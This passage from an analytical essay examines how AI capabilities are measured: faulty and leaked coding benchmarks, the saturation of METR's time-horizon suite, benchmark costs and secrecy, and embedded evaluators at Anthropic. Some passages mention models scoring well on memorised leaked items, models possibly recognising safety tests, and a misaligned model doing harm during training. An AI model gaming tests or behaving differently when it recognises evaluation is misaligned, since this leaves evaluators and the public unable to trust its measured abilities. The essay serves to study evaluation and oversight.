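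A larger test set reduces noise, though halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Adding items does not fix the faulty ones. If SWE-bench Verified had 2,000 problems and the same proportion of faulty checks, its scores would be more precise but just as distorted.

### Audit trails and retirement rules

Ganhotra proposes that coding benchmarks have "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of a manual review, a list of the unstated requirements in the checks, the steps taken against leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. He wants the same for companies' internal tests, such as the one the coding-tool maker Cursor used to promote its Composer 2.5 model.

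The second score could change which model ranks higher. In the earlier example of two models on SWE-bench Verified, memorised fixes put the weaker model almost three points ahead, but it would trail by four points if only the 418 sound problems were counted.

Audits take a lot of work, however. According to Ganhotra, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that OpenAI had flagged in SWE-bench Pro, a total of 1,430 reviews. Publishing a list of unstated requirements also shows developers what the checks require, so test-makers would do better to repair or remove those tasks. And people can still use a doubtful number after a warning, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5.5.

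Test-makers could also announce in advance what would lead them to retire a benchmark, such as an audit that finds faults in more than a tenth of its items. That rule would have retired both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It would also have spared OpenAI from deciding when to retire a test on which its own products competed. There is little evidence on how such rules work in practice, and they depend on someone paying for the audit. A rule based only on how close the top scores are would be easier to apply, but a developer that trained on leaked items could spread the scores out and keep a benchmark in use after it had stopped being useful.

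### How METR's task suite reached its limit

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. To keep up with better models, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which gave tighter estimates for recent models. But only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

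*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

Five long tasks are too few to estimate a model's time horizon precisely. Suppose each takes 16 hours and a model passes three. Its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, its time horizon could be anywhere from under three hours to almost 290. Results on shorter tasks narrow this range, but they help less once a model passes nearly all of them. With 50 of the 16-hour tasks and 30 passes, those tasks alone would give a range of about 13 to 45 hours.

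In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of the suite, at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR considers measurements beyond that point unreliable. This limit is sensible because the suite can still measure weaker models. Even so, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay some results or lead it to skip a model.

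Critics had other objections to the suite, which longer tasks of the same kind would not answer. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering problems, which developers already trained for. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that the tasks were unrealistic and that METR had timed a small, biased sample of people. METR had acknowledged many of the differences from real work, including automatic scoring and the absence of other agents.

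### The November 2026 update

METR made its next attempt on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

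In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If the account of the design task is right, test-makers cannot yet solve their shortage of hard items by asking models to write them. But the account is third-hand, and the specialists who judged what was "useful" design evaluations for a living. A test that doesn't meet their needs could still help a company with simpler needs. Models can also help in other ways, as BenchJack showed by repairing flawed benchmarks.

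The new tasks make the results more relevant but harder to interpret. Newsroom America describes the longer tasks as "estimated" to take people far more time than the original ones. An estimate is much cheaper than hiring someone to do a task that takes weeks, but any error in it carries over into the time horizon. If METR estimates that a task takes 100 hours when it takes 50, a model that completes it will look more capable than it is.

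### Measures without a pass mark

METR has also tried a measure with no fixed top score, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR's first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of work for each further 1% gain in speed. If an agent gains 1% for $1,000 and then stops improving, its expenditure horizon is $2,500, the amount people would need to spend to match it.

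METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR based its estimate of the human cost on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates of the work behind each step, and stresses that it is very uncertain. The contest is also public, so later models can learn its winning methods from their training data.

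Test-makers can also study how models perform in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatic grading favours tidy tasks, and he compares METR's trend with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. Models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

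Part of this gap comes from whose work is timed. METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for that difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. In workplace data, unlike in a fixed test, the success rate can also stay flat while ability rises, because staff may give improved models harder tasks of the same length. The companies choose what to release, and only they can check it.

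### Why hard items cost so much

METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, according to Lee. He doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and cost more than $1 million. By comparison, the science benchmark GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024.

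The million-dollar figure implies about $312 an hour, roughly six times METR's minimum. Specialists charge more than ordinary programmers, and some attempts will fail, so the true cost probably lies between the two rates. The table applies both rates to 50 tasks with two testers each.

| Length of each task | Total hours | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $312.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1,600 | $80,000 | $500,000 |
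| 32 hours | 3,200 | $160,000 | $1 million |
| 160 hours | 16,000 | $800,000 | $5 million |

These figures exclude the cost of designing the tasks. If time horizons double every four months, the best models would move from 32-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in a little over nine months, and the cost of timing people would rise fivefold. Lee expects that tasks of 40, 80, 160 hours and so on would keep METR's suite useful for at least a couple more years. That looks optimistic if the tasks stop at 160 hours, because going from 30 hours to 160 takes about 2.4 doublings, or ten months at the four-month pace and 16 months at the slower pace Lee assumes.

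Esposito and Zhang make a more general version of this argument. They write C(θ) for the minimum cost of producing an item of difficulty θ and assume that:

C′(θ) > 0 and C″(θ) > 0

Harder items cost more, and each step in difficulty is assumed to add more to the cost than the last. Useful items have to be about as hard as the best models can manage, so under this assumption their cost rises at an increasing rate as models improve. METR's costs fit this pattern if each step in difficulty is a doubling of task length. Costs also depend on the kind of test. A mathematics problem needs an expert to write it and others to check the answer, but nobody has to spend weeks on a timed attempt to solve it.

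Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies spend too little on good benchmarks. Everyone who relies on a benchmark benefits from its quality, but its maker receives only a fraction α of that value. If V is the total value, B the benchmark's validity, I the investment and C(I) its cost, society would want to maximise V(B) − C(I), while the maker maximises:

αV(B) − C(I)

For example, suppose that investing I million dollars in a benchmark creates 2√I million dollars of value for everyone. The best investment for society is $1 million, which creates $2 million of value. A maker that receives 30% of the value will invest only $90,000, creating $600,000 of value, even though the next dollar invested would create more than three dollars of value for society.

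Companies pay for tests when they can keep the benefit to themselves. Cisco built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them, according to Axios. Outsiders cannot use or check such tests.

Esposito and Zhang use data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour, to argue that expert judgement is scarce. Such a platform benefits if AI companies believe that only highly paid experts can write good test items. Its data may accurately show that some experts earn a premium, but that premium also reflects demand from developers who want expert material for training, so it does not show how much a valid benchmark has to cost.

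Public funding would help with the underinvestment but would not make tests faster to build. The UK's AI Security Institute took five months to build Zero Energy, and the best models saturated it on first use.

### Publishing the items or keeping them secret

Publishing test items lets outsiders find mistakes, such as the broken checks in SWE-bench Pro, but it also exposes the answers. Keeping items secret, as with CAISI's PortBench, protects them better, but outsiders then have to trust the makers to have written sound and fair tasks.

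As a compromise, METR has published a few examples and kept most of its tasks secret. This let Marcus read some of the examples, and in *The latest AI scaling graph* he praised their quality, though he rejected METR's use of human time to measure difficulty. But a few good examples cannot show whether the hidden tasks are equally good, especially when the test's makers choose which ones to publish.

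Esposito and Zhang propose keeping a benchmark's current items secret while publishing the procedures for recruiting experts, checking answers, testing for leaks and calculating scores. They argue that publishing items reduces a benchmark's validity and that publishing procedures increases it. Under their proposal, an independent body would govern the benchmark, and public money would pay for new items.

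An independent team, sworn to secrecy, could audit such a benchmark without exposing all of it by examining, say, 60 randomly chosen items from a set of 600. If the team finds no faults, the makers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all items are faulty. If 18 of the 60 are faulty, the benchmark probably has problems as serious as SWE-bench Pro's. The team must choose the sample itself, since the makers could otherwise show it only their best items.

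The proposal is more convincing for tests of ability than for tests of safety. Developers can still use published procedures to train models on similar tasks, but in a coding test some of the resulting gain is real skill. In a safety test, published procedures may help future models recognise that they are being tested. Evaluators might then have to show some procedures only to an auditor, and the public would again have to take the results on trust.

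### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators have traditionally tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. By July 2026, some told Axios that they had only days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers, and it limited how much they could use the model. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

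Testing only before release can also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack supports his point.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company can look at training records, unreleased models and internal test results, so they depend less on any single benchmark. A developer would also find it harder to show them only its best model variant.

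METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed example so far. METR set out to examine Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that they saw internal scores and information about training, and interviewed the people who build the models.

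METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. No ordinary benchmark could have supported this estimate, because part of the evidence came from three internal models better than any the public had seen.

But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected details that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could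 and could not discuss.

These terms are better than the right of approval OpenAI had over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because readers at least know where evidence is missing. But readers still cannot settle disagreements about that evidence. METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause of the speed-up, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. The redacted evidence might show who is right. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other evaluators with the same access could have reached a different estimate.

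The result does not clearly show whether METR was independent. The finding put Anthropic close to a threshold the company had said it had not reached, which suggests METR did not simply repeat its host's view. But a report of rapid progress can attract investors, and Anthropic held a large public share offering around that time.

METR could not do this work if a company refused to give it access. Funding is a smaller concern because, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropy, and AI companies provide free computing credits but no money.

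Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. The Indian Express describes METR as a 30-person organisation, so six would be a fifth of its staff. METR could not do the same at five companies without stopping its other work. Evaluators who spend months among a company's employees may also come to share their assumptions. Closer access is also likely to mean that evaluators' reports contain more confidential information.

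Mother Jones notes that the arrangement still falls far short of the independence required of bank examiners, and that access depends on company policy. State laws, agreements with the White House and proposals in Congress are slowly producing requirements for independent audits. With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Lawmakers would still have to decide who else may see the evidence, since a regulator or a second evaluator could check redacted material without giving it to competitors.
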